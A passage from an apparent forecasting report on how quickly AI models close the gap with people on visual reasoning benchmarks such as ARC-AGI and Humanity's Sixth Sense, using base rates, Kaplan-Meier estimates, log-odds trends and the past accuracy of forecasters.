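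The two slow tests both require a model to read exact quantities from an image, such as the angle of a clock hand or the number of bottles on a shelf. A rough impression is rarely enough, and a model cannot make up for a poor reading by reasoning well afterwards, since that reasoning is comparatively easy. In the physics test, by contrast, a rough reading of the ramps may be enough to choose among three buckets.

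Their starting positions offer another explanation. BabyVision began near the steep middle of the S-curve, and ZeroBench began at the bottom. On that view, ZeroBench is the same kind of test at an earlier stage, and its score could still rise quickly.

ClockBench helps separate the two explanations because its best score was already about 39% within weeks of release. If its curve were as steep as the original ARC-AGI's, general progress of 14 index points a year would have raised that score to about 74% in six months. It reached about 50%, close to the 53% that WeirdML's shallower curve would give. Starting in the steep part of the scale was not enough to produce a fast rise, so starting position is an incomplete explanation. However, one test with an uncertain scoring history can't prove that exact reading is what slows models down.

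## How often hard benchmarks are solved, and how fast

On four of seven visual tests that people find easy, models closed half the gap with people within nine months. On a fifth test they took five years, and for the other two the record is too short to tell. A forecaster can use these histories to calculate a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in similar past cases. With so few cases, the base rate depends heavily on which tests the forecaster includes and how they are counted.

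### Choices that come before the counting

A reference class is a set of past cases used for comparison. For a new test such as Humanity's Sixth Sense, a natural reference class is visual tests that people found easy and on which the best model scored far below people at release. This includes the three ARC-AGI versions, the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, ClockBench, BabyVision and Humanity's Sixth Sense itself. It excludes ZeroBench, which has no human baseline and whose writers did not try to keep it easy.

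The measured speed also depends on the starting date. Scores on the physics test are usually dated by model release, so the starting date depends on which model is counted first. In Epoch AI's table of scores up to September 2025, GPT-4o (November 2024) has 40%, GPT-4.5 (February 2025) has 45%, o4-mini (April 2025) has 58% and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 66%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 91% in November 2025. Models took twelve months to get halfway from their starting score to the human score of 100% if we count from GPT-4o, nine months from GPT-4.5 and seven from o4-mini.

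The choice of threshold also matters. Closing half the gap to human performance is a useful threshold because a test can cross it while its human baseline is still in dispute. Saturation, meaning that models match people, is closer to what most readers mean by "solved", but it depends heavily on the choice of baseline.

Finally, some tests are censored cases, meaning they had not crossed the threshold as of their last known score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the best ClockBench score as 50.1%, against 90.1% for people. That score was 1.6 points short of the halfway threshold about seven months after the test's release. Dropping ClockBench from the count would make progress look too fast, because the tests that crossed quickly would remain, but counting it as a failure would understate progress, because it may have crossed a month later.

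### Half the gap, worked by hand

| Test | Clock starts | Starting score | People | Halfway | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% | 98% | 49% | crossed at 61 months |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3% | 62% | 32.5% | crossed by 8 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | March 2026 | 0.5% | 100% | 50% | crossed at 5 months |
| Visual Physics Comprehension Test | February 2025 | 45% | 100% | 72.5% | crossed at 9 months |
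| ClockBench | September 2025 | 13.3% | 90.1% | 51.7% | censored at 7 months |
| BabyVision | January 2026 | 49.7% | 94.1% | 71.9% | crossed by 6 months, with Python |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | October 2026 | 53.6% | 93.1% | 73.4% | censored at 1 month |

The Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use for survival times, lets a censored case count for as long as its record lasts. Each time a test crosses the threshold, the method multiplies the share still standing by:

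1 − (tests crossing now) / (tests still under observation)

| Month | Under observation | Crossing | Share still short of halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 6 | 5 | BabyVision | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 8 | 3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 9 | 2 | physics test | 44% × 1/2 = 22% |
| 61 | 1 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |

An estimated 78% of these visual reasoning tests get halfway within a year, and the estimated median time to get there is eight months. Humanity's Sixth Sense drops out of the count before any test gets halfway, so it doesn't affect these estimates. ClockBench is under observation in months 5 and 6 but no longer by month 8.

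A standard 95% interval around that 78% runs from 39% to 99%. This is too narrow, because the calculation assumes the tests are independent and three of them come from one series. BabyVision may not belong in the count, since its January score was without tools and its July score was with them, but removing it lowers the estimate only to 73%.

### Matching people takes longer to judge

The same seven tests provide almost no evidence about saturation. AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed 62%, the success rate of its human participants, by April 2026 (month 13). *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the better of two human testers scored 98% on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize's results page shows Claude Fable 5 at 98.5% in June 2026 (month 79). The records for the other five tests all end within nine months, with AI scores still below the human score.

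The method then says that no test saturates within 12 months and that half do within 24. That "half" means one of the two tests still under observation at month 13. Two reasonable changes to the inputs move it a long way:

| Human baseline for ARC-AGI-2 | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 | Saturated by 12 months | Saturated by 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% of attempts | standard | 0% | 50% |
| 62% of attempts | adapted, counting 99.9% as human level | 17% | 58% |
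| 100% solvable | standard | 0% | 0% |

The typical time to saturation for visual tests therefore depends mostly on the choice of baseline. The time to close half the gap is less precise than it looks, but it is at least based on five crossings of the halfway point.

### How many tests jumped

Scores on ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and the physics test clearly rose by at least 30 points in their first year, while scores on ARC-AGI-1 clearly did not. BabyVision and ClockBench are debatable. Scores on BabyVision rose 41 points, but with Python added. On ClockBench, the gain was 37 points over the launch score, but only 11 over the score of the best model available within weeks of the launch.

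| Which tests count | Share that jumped within 12 months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clear jumps only | 73% | 31% to 99% |
| BabyVision and ClockBench counted as jumps | 83% | 48% to 99% |
| Clear jumps only, with ZeroBench added to the class | 58% | 23% to 94% |

These are also Kaplan-Meier estimates, and the 24-month figures are the same because no test made its first jump in its second year. This is only weak evidence that late jumps are rare, since ARC-AGI-1 is the only test without a first-year jump whose record covers the whole second year. It jumped in its sixth year.

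### Sixty text benchmarks at one moment

Akhtar and colleagues assembled a larger sample of 60 benchmarks and recorded 14 properties of each. They selected tests that appeared in at least five of 61 reports published by major developers between January 2022 and November 2025, then added others to fill gaps. They excluded anything with images, so all 60 are text tests.

Their saturation index asks whether the top five models are too close together to tell apart. For a test with *n* questions, top score s₁ and fifth-best score s₅:

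SE(s)² = s(1 − s) / √n

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²)

index = exp(−R²)

R is the spread of the top five models' scores divided by its standard error. When the scores are identical, R is 0 and the index is 1. As R grows, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. By that measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, 14 of them very highly.

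The ordinary formula divides by *n*, but they used the square root of *n* to stop a few enormous tests from dominating. For a test of 400 questions on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth scores 80%, the index is 0.45 with √n and practically zero with *n*. When they tried the ordinary formula on all 60 tests, the ranking hardly changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the tests stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the figure of 29 depends heavily on which formula is used.

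Of the benchmarks under 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over 60 months old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. In a joint analysis, age and the number of questions were still the most consistent predictors. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because having more questions shrinks the standard error, which lowers the index.

Keeping the questions secret made no detectable difference either. Akhtar and colleagues reject the idea that private tests last longer, but only four of the 60 tests were private, which is too few to rule it out. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the saturation rate of private tests in general would run from about 7% to 93%.

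### Why the snapshot gives no waiting time

The share of tests solved is 43% in the first two years and 55% after five. These age groups are unlikely to show how quickly tests are solved, because that would mean almost none are solved between years two and five. Sampling probably explains part of the small gap. A test that was solved in 2020 and dropped out of use had little chance of appearing in five developer reports after 2022, so the older tests in the sample are disproportionately those that stayed hard.

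A snapshot also shows only whether a test is saturated on the day it is taken, not when the test became saturated. And a test can stop being saturated in this sense, because one new model that pulls ahead of the rest will lower the index.

A bigger problem is that the index can be high on a test that models mostly fail. The five models in Kimi's results from July 2026 score between 17% and 23% on ZeroBench without tools, with five attempts per question. If those are treated as ordinary scores on 100 questions, the index is 0.89. The same models score between 81.2% and 90.5% on BabyVision, close to the adult score, but the index there is only 0.49, so ZeroBench counts as more saturated. Akhtar and colleagues would call the ZeroBench case stagnation, but their formula uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish stagnation from saturation.

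ARC-AGI shows how quickly a snapshot of benchmark saturation can become outdated. It has been listed among the expert-made tests that remained unsaturated despite long exposure, while Akhtar and colleagues' conference slides describe version 1 as a case of stagnation that a breakthrough later ended. By November 2026, ten entries on ARC Prize's results page had the same version 1 score of 98.5%, which would give an index of exactly 1.

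### Older collections

Earlier researchers did follow benchmarks through time. *Dynabench* (2021), by Douwe Kiela and colleagues, observed that models once needed decades to pass human performance on a benchmark and now routinely did so within a few years. It made the point with a chart that became widely known. For a 2023 update, *Plotting Progress in AI*, Contextual AI spelled out the scale:

(score − human score) / |starting score − human score|

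Every test starts at −1 and human performance is 0, so −0.5 is half the gap. BabyVision's July score would be −0.08 on this scale. According to the update, models saturated GLUE, a set of language tasks, within a year. They saturated its replacement, SuperGLUE, even sooner, although it was meant to last longer. Researchers responded with much harder tests, and the curves became slightly less steep.

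Both charts show well-known benchmarks. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) tried to cover all benchmarks in language and computer vision, and collected 3,765. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates. Just 654 had enough data to classify the shape of their progress, which required at least five record-setting results spread over a year or more.

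Those 654 benchmarks supplied 1,079 curves, since some use several metrics. Of these, 43% rose steadily, and 35% rose early and then levelled off. Only 22% stayed flat for a long time and then rose suddenly, which is the pattern a forecaster looking at a low score hopes or fears to see. The curves show little about how close models came to human performance, because Ott and colleagues measured each one against its own first and best results. A test that researchers gave up on at 40% can therefore look the same as one they finished at 99%.

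### Do tests that are easy for people fall faster?

Tests built to be hard for experts make a natural comparison, because they too begin with plenty of room.

Stanford HAI reports a 30-point gain in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, where o1 began at 8%. That is exactly enough to count as a jump. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, just missed a jump in its first year. Epoch AI's table shows the best score rising from 42% to 62% in ten months, then reaching 77% in the thirteenth. Scores on FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems from November 2024, rose from 2% to 25% by the following August. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

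Scores jumped within about a year on one of these three expert tests, and within two years on all three. On the tests that are easy for people, scores jumped within one year on roughly three in four. With so few tests, chance could easily produce this difference. The two groups also come from different years.

Epoch AI's table allows a fairer comparison over the same twelve months. It includes SimpleBench, a set of common-sense text questions that people find easy.

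| Test | Designed to be | Best model released by September 2024 | Best model released by September 2025 | Share of the remaining room gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | hard for non-experts | 62% | 87% | 66% |
| FrontierMath | hard for experts | 2% | 25% | 23% |
| SimpleBench | easy for people | 42% | 62% | 34% |
| Visual Physics Comprehension Test | easy for people | 34% | 66% | 48% |

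Relative to the room left for improvement, both the largest and the smallest gains were on expert tests. Scores rose 30 points only on the physics test, where the starting score comes from one small model, GPT-4o mini, guessing at random. Measured from GPT-4o's score two months later, the gain is 26 points. These results don't suggest that models solve a test sooner because people find it easy.

If anything, results from the following year suggest the opposite. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the hardest part of FrontierMath but got barely half of Humanity's Sixth Sense right. Knowing that a test is easy for people may still help forecasters in another way, because it guarantees that the tasks are possible and that a top score can be reached.

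### What the record leaves out

The AI Index charts eleven well-known benchmarks against human performance, and its text names only two, both tests of software agents, as still below the human level. This list leans towards benchmarks that models have solved, because people remember those. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models on 55 vision benchmarks in September 2026 and grouped the results into 34 capabilities. The best model matched or beat the human score on only five of the 16 capabilities that have one. But the paper deliberately favoured tests on which models still had room to improve, so neither source gives an unbiased rate.

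The Kaplan-Meier method assumes that a test's disappearance from the record is unrelated to how its scores were going. But developers may abandon a test because models have finished it or because their own model does badly on it, and these reasons push the estimate in opposite directions. A simple count avoids this assumption. Of the seven visual tests, four crossed halfway within a year, one did not and two are unknown, so the true share that crossed within a year is between 57% and 86%. Adding the 2024 tests *BLINK* and *Vision language models are blind*, and treating their first-year outcomes as unknown, widens the range to between 44% and 89%.

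Developers also choose which results to publish. Kimi's table gives BabyVision scores only with Python, the setup that produces higher scores. Stanford HAI notes that outside testers have found models doing worse than their developers reported. ARC Prize runs its own tests, which makes its series the most trustworthy record here but also gives it more weight in the base rate than its subject matter deserves.

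Every figure so far is for the best model, whose score can rise long before other models' scores do. ARC Prize's results page lists GPT-6 at 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026 and xAI's Grok 4.7, from the same month, at 10.05%. A jump in the best score may therefore be a poor guide to what a particular user's model can do.

The pace has also changed. In an Epoch AI podcast on whether benchmarks are doomed, the host said that most current tests last months and very good ones last a year or two. Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, was less pessimistic, noting that GPQA lasted about two years. He also described three spurts in which models solved a batch of tests, around the arrival of GPT-4, the first reasoning models and working coding agents. A base rate averaged over these spurts will be too low during a spurt and too high between spurts.

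ARC-AGI-1 carries all the weight of the slower years. Without it, the first Kaplan-Meier table would show every test getting halfway within nine months.

The latest jump in scores explains only part of this result. At the end of May 2026, the best models still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, and both that test and BabyVision were censored. The same calculation run then would have estimated that 67% of tests get halfway within a year, compared with the later estimate of 78%.

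### Two reference classes for one forecast

A forecaster estimating the chance that scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense will jump by October 2027 could reasonably look at other tests released since 2025 that are easy for people, counting results with ordinary tools allowed. This reference class makes sense because the pace of progress has changed and people use models with tools. Scores have jumped on all four tests in the class whose outcomes are decided: ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3, the physics test and BabyVision. The other two are undecided.

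Another sensible class is tests that models answer from a picture without tools, because Humanity's Sixth Sense produces its headline score that way. ZeroBench now counts, but the ARC-AGI puzzles don't, because models receive them as text. Scores jumped within a year on the physics test but not on ZeroBench. ClockBench and BabyVision lack a full year of comparable scores, which leaves one jump in two tests.

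Nobody should read four out of four as certainty. Laplace's rule of succession, an old correction for small samples, adds one success and one failure to the count:

- recent tests, tools allowed: (4 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 83%
- picture tests, no tools: (1 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 50%

The first figure is somewhat too high because a test counts as a success as soon as its scores jump, but as a failure only after a full year without a jump.

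Rasheed and colleagues' results offer a third view and show that the threshold matters as much as the class. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, trailed people on 13 of the 16 capabilities with a human score. GPT-6 Astra, released six and a half months later, closed at least half of the gap on nine of those 13 but did not gain 30 points on any of them. Its largest gain was 22.8 points, in reasoning about three-dimensional scenes and multiple views. Some of the improvement is the difference between two companies' models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro may not have been the best available in February. Still, the same results count as rapid progress by one threshold and as no jump by the other, mainly because most of the starting scores were already above 65%.

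Humanity's Sixth Sense starts at 53.6%, so a 30-point jump would close about three-quarters of the gap between models and people. The picture-only class is the closer match, since over half of the models' failures on this test came from misreading visible things, but that class has only two cases.

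## Predicting the date, and how well forecasters have done

Base rates give a 50% or 83% chance of a jump on Humanity's Sixth Sense by October 2027, depending on the reference class. Neither figure accounts for how models have been doing on this test. Base rates also barely help predict when models will match people, which is a harder question. A forecaster can also extend the test's own trend, forecast general capability and convert it into a score, or ask people who follow the field. On Humanity's Sixth Sense, the first two methods give dates that span almost two years.

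### A trend line on the log-odds

A straight line through percentage scores eventually passes 100%, so forecasters often draw the line through the log-odds instead:

log-odds = ln(score / (1 − score))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6, so going from 90% to 99% is slightly more progress on this scale than going from 50% to 90%. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses an S-curve in which the log-odds equal the benchmark's slope times the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If capability grows steadily, the log-odds rise in a straight line.

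On Humanity's Sixth Sense, Guo and colleagues report scores of 30.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 93.1% for humans. In log-odds, Astra scored 0.99 higher than Sol. The human score is another 2.46 higher, or about 2.5 more gains of the same size.

Turning steps into months requires release dates. OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026 (OpenAI, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026) and began releasing Astra 69 days later, on 3 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). At that pace of one step every 69 days, 2.5 more steps would take about 171 days and end in February 2027.

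The answer is very different for Anthropic's models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

| Earlier model | Later model | Days between releases | Step in log-odds | Steps left to 93.1% | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
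| GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% | 69 | 0.99 | 2.5 | February 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5, 34.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 53.6% | 86 | 0.79 | 3.1 | May 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5, 34.5% | Claude Opus 5.5, 44.6% | 105 | 0.42 | 6.6 | August 2028 |

The two companies' lines end 18 months apart. The middle row, which mixes companies, fits the question best because the forecast is about the best score from anyone. Using that row means assuming that Claude Fable 5 would have held the record in June.

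A line through two points depends heavily on which points the forecaster picks. GPT-6 Sol, the successor in name to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 31.2%, a step of only 0.06. At that rate, models would need 60 more steps to match people. Measuring Anthropic's progress from Claude Opus 5 instead of Claude Fable 5 raises the step from 0.42 to 0.61 and cuts the number of steps left from 6.6 to 4.6.

Sampling error also makes the date uncertain. Given the margins of error that Guo and colleagues report, Anthropic's true step could be between 0.20 and 0.65, which puts the date between December 2027 and October 2030. This range assumes the two models' errors are independent, but both models answered the same questions, so the real range is probably somewhat narrower.

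Release dates are also a poor measure of how quickly models improve. Companies develop several models in parallel, so the difference between two models released 69 days apart may reflect much more than 69 days of research. If a step like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra normally takes six months, OpenAI's line reaches the human score at the end of November 2027 instead of in February.

The line also assumes that a perfect score is possible. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the real maximum is 95%. The human score is then 98% of the maximum, much further up the curve, and OpenAI's line reaches it in May 2027. Near the top of the scale, a small number of faulty questions can make the predicted date months later.

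Nor can a forecaster borrow the size of the step from another test. OpenAI published scores for the same two models on many benchmarks, and the steps differ enormously:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Step in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 0.07 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 0.43 |
| Humanity's Sixth Sense | 30.0% | 53.6% | 0.99 |
| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a computer screen) | 76.9% | 92.7% | 1.34 |
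| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 1.84 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 7.8% | 62.7% | 2.99 |

The ARC-AGI-3 row uses ARC Prize's score for Astra on the standard harness. With the adapted harness's score of 99.9%, the step would be 9.4, partly because a one-point gain near 100% is a larger change in log-odds than the same gain near 50%.

### From the capability index to a score

The capability index has a much longer trend than the benchmark's two releases, so a forecaster can extend the index and convert the result into a benchmark score. The conversion depends on the benchmark's slope, meaning how much the log-odds of the score rise per index point. Nobody has published a slope for Humanity's Sixth Sense. Closing the remaining gap of 2.46 in log-odds between models and people would take about 12 index points with the original ARC-AGI's slope (0.21), or about 31 with WeirdML's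 (0.08). At 14 index points a year, models would match people in July 2027 with the first slope or November 2028 with the second.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, used the index for her 2026 predictions in Planned Obsolescence. Gemini 3 Pro then held the top score, 154, and the top score had recently been rising by 15.5 points a year. Her median forecast for 31 December 2026 was 169. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 169, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. With seven weeks left in the year, the top score was already five points above her forecast, or about four months of progress at the pace she assumed. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI re-estimates the index as new results come in, but this is a small error for a forecast made a year ahead.

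Converting the index into a benchmark score was much less accurate. Cotra calculated that an index of 169 implied about 85% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, but guessed 80% because she expected progress to slow near the top. Astra, with an index of 169, scored 97.6% on the second version of Tier 4, the hardest tier. Even if Tier 4 were no harder than the rest, 85% and 97.6% are almost 2.0 apart in log-odds. An error that large would equal four-fifths of the distance left on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

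An index forecast can thus be nearly right about models in general but far off on one benchmark. On a visual test that developers neglect, the error could be in the opposite direction.

### A score on a date, or a date for a score

Forecasting questions can be about the score on a given date, as Cotra's were, or about the date when models will reach a given score. The best score on a benchmark cannot fall as long as the rules stay the same, so the probabilities for the two kinds of question have to be consistent. For example, the chance that models reach 93.1% by the end of October 2027 is the same as the chance that the best score on that day is at least 93.1%.

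For single best guesses, by contrast, the same error in the score means a larger error in the date when the score is high. At the pace in the middle row of the first table, the score rises by about seven points a month when it is near 50%, but by less than two points a month when it is near 93%. A five-point error in the score therefore corresponds to less than a month near 50% and almost three months near 93%.

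Predicting the next score is easiest relative to predicting the date of a jump when models score near zero, because a score of zero gives little information about when scores will rise. A forecaster who expects a near-zero score next quarter will probably be right, but could still misjudge the date models reach 50% by more than a year.

A date also has no upper limit, and the event may never happen. If faulty questions keep the highest possible score below the human score, models will never match the human score, however capable they become. A forecast of a date should therefore include the probability that the event has not happened by some deadline.

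### What earlier forecasters got wrong

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best model at the time scored about 7%. Forecasters expected about 13%, and the actual score was about 50%. In log-odds, the rise from 7% to 50% is slightly larger than the rise still needed on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

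The tournament also included a visual question about recognising what people are doing with everyday objects in short video clips. Forecasters expected a score of about 73%, and the best model reached about 75%. Video scores had been rising slowly through the upper half of the scale, where a trend is easy to see, while scores on MATH were near the bottom.

A larger tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what later happened:

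| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' errors on the three benchmarks are closer to one large mistake than to three, because a forecaster who underestimates the pace of language models in general will be wrong about all three. Their probabilities would make the three results together a one-in-740 event only if the results were independent. Correct forecasts on several visual benchmarks are likewise weaker evidence of skill than the same number of independent successes would be.

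Both groups gave their lowest probability to the Olympiad result, and that question asked for the year of an event rather than a score on a fixed date. This fits the idea that dates are harder to predict than scores, but it is only one question.

Across the 38 tournament questions with known answers, individual forecasters did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no sign that it beat the trend rule. However, many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, such as the cost of hydrogen. A rule that predicts no change does well on those questions but would have failed on MATH.

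Test designers may not know how models will do on their tests either, as ARC Prize found when Astra played its games more efficiently than people did.

### Why forecasts for 2025 were better

At the end of 2024, a website called AI Digest began asking people to predict how AI would progress in 2025. Epoch AI analysed the answers of 421 participants, most of whom had some experience in AI. The survey asked for the best score on five benchmarks at the end of the year:

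| Test | Best score at first | Best score after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | not given | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | not given | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, 1 = expert baseline) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

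Two of the five median forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was closer than the one for OSWorld in percentage points, but both missed by about 0.55 in log-odds, because SWE-bench scores were nearer 100%, where each percentage point is a larger change in log-odds. The Cybench forecast missed by 1.03 in log-odds. Across the four tests scored in percentages, the root-mean-square error was about 0.65 in log-odds.

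Models had already moved beyond near-zero scores on most of these tests when the survey opened. On FrontierMath the best score was still 2%, but OpenAI announced o3's 24% on 20 December 2024, while the survey was running. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 138 made their forecasts before o3 and 275 after it. Measured in log-odds, the rise from 2% to 24% was almost four-fifths of the whole rise to 40.7%, so most participants were predicting only roughly the last fifth.

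Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December, a week before the announcement. She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, but still finished third of the 421. Her ranking suggests that most individuals did considerably worse than the group's median.

The participants may also have done better than those in 2022 because they expected faster progress. Half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But participants who expected this by 2030 predicted benchmark results no more accurately than those who expected it later.

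Participants' reasons for their forecasts help explain the misses. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the S-curve, and so predicted close to 90%. Epoch AI found that all the models it had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve nearly every problem that any of them had solved. The argument was sound for the middle of the curve, but it led forecasters to expect the fast climb to continue for too long. Forecasters could make the same mistake with Humanity's Sixth Sense, where scores are now in the middle of the curve.

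Forecasting a published score partly means predicting who will run the test and how. On Cybench, many participants thought that companies would avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous. Others judged the test to be hard and did not extrapolate from its past scores. The actual result was 32 of the 39 tasks that Anthropic had rebuilt, out of 40 in the full test. The final RE-Bench score came from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have done better.

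None of the five benchmarks tests visual reasoning. OSWorld comes closest to the kind of test this report covers, because its tasks are ones office workers do without much thought, such as adding page numbers to a document. Forecasters expected OSWorld scores to rise by more than 35 points, and they rose by 48. AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a similar survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January, but its forecasts can't be scored until the year ends.

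### A forecast for October 2027

Scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense are no longer at the floor, so it is now more like the tests in the 2025 survey than like MATH in 2021. The best score has to reach 83.6% to count as a jump. The lines based on OpenAI's two models, on Claude Fable 5 and Astra, and on the index with the steeper slope reach that score between December 2026 and March 2027. The lines based on Anthropic's two models and on the index with the shallower slope reach it in December 2027, two months too late.

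An early check favours the slower lines. On 22 October 2026, seven weeks after Astra's release, the best score Scale Labs listed was Gemini 4 Argon's 55.4%, with an error margin of 4.2 points. Projecting from Astra's score gives 70% for that date at OpenAI's pace, 64% at the mixed pace and about 58% at Anthropic's, and only the last is within the margin. But seven weeks is a short time, and records rise in steps. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both came out in November, and their scores would make a better check.

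The five lines rise by between 1.1 and 5.2 a year in log-odds. A pace of 2.0 is below the middle of that range, which seems right given the October result. It would take the best score from 55.4% to about 90% by October 2027. The typical error in the 2025 survey was 0.65, but that was for the median of hundreds of people, so 1.0 is a more cautious figure for a single forecast. If the errors follow a bell curve in log-odds, the forecast is:

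- a two-in-three chance that the best score is between 77% and 96%
- about a 70% chance of at least 83.6%, which would be a jump
- about a 35% chance of at least 93.1%, which would match people

The 70% chance of a jump lies between the two base rates, but it depends on the assumed pace. It falls to about 40% at a pace of 1.1 a year and rises to 97% at 3.3, the pace of the mixed line. The 35% is probably a little high, because models had not matched people within a year on the standard setup of any visual test in the base-rate record, and the calculation doesn't account for faulty questions.

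This forecast applies to pass@1 on all 522 questions, without tools and with Claude Opus 5 as the judge, so that people can later agree on whether it came true. On a subset of 388 questions, Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 41.2% to 57.7% when it ran in Claude Code. That gain equals more than five months of progress at Anthropic's pace, and it puts the model ahead of Astra's score without tools. The choice of judge matters less. Scores fell by an average of 2.4 points when Guo and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra instead, which is about a month of progress at the assumed pace when scores are near 83.6%.

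The leaderboard's rules could also leave the forecast unresolved. Scale Labs features a model only the first time the model's developer encounters the prompts. If it applies this rule strictly to Humanity's Sixth Sense, later models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may never appear on the leaderboard. Results from other testers who use the same questions, setup and judge should therefore count too.

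## What causes a jump, and whether wider capability rises with it

The 70% chance of a jump on Humanity's Sixth Sense covers jumps with different causes. OpenAI might train a model that is better at almost everything, or it might collect ten thousand photographs of bookshelves and parked cars and train a model on questions about what fits where. Either approach might raise the score by 30 points, but only the first is likely to improve the model at other tasks, such as checking contracts.

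### Better models and longer reasoning

New models often reason for longer than old ones, so a gain between generations could come from better training or just from more thinking. Guo and colleagues recorded how many tokens (word fragments) each model wrote while reasoning about a question, which helps to separate the two:

| Change of model | Score on Humanity's Sixth Sense | Thinking tokens per question |
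|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 to Claude Opus 5.5 | 30.5% to 44.6% | 2,888 to 1,496 |
| GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol | 31.2% to 46.6% | 3,298 to 2,298 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.8% to 41.6% | 1,858 to 10,407 |

The Claude and GPT models gained 14 and 15 points with shorter reasoning. The Gemini model wrote more than five times as much as its predecessor but gained less than two points, which is within the margin of error. Longer reasoning therefore can't explain the large gains in this table.

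Guo and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of three models while leaving everything else alone. They published the results by category. Weighting each category by its number of questions gives these overall scores:

| Model | Medium effort | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 46% | 48% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 44% | 45% | not reported |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40% | 40% | not reported | not reported |

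Only Astra gained much. Its score on questions about social roles and norms rose from 31% to 47%, while its score on questions about what someone could reach started and ended at 22%. Each model tried each question only once per setting, whereas Astra's 53.6% at maximum effort in the main results is an average over three attempts. A difference of three or four points between settings may therefore be due to chance.

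Effort made a far bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra's score on the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the effort setting. One likely reason is that a player can test a guess about the rules by trying a move. A model that misjudges the width of a gap in a photograph gets no such correction, however long it reasons. Gains from longer reasoning should therefore carry over to mathematics, programming and games, but much less to reading photographs.

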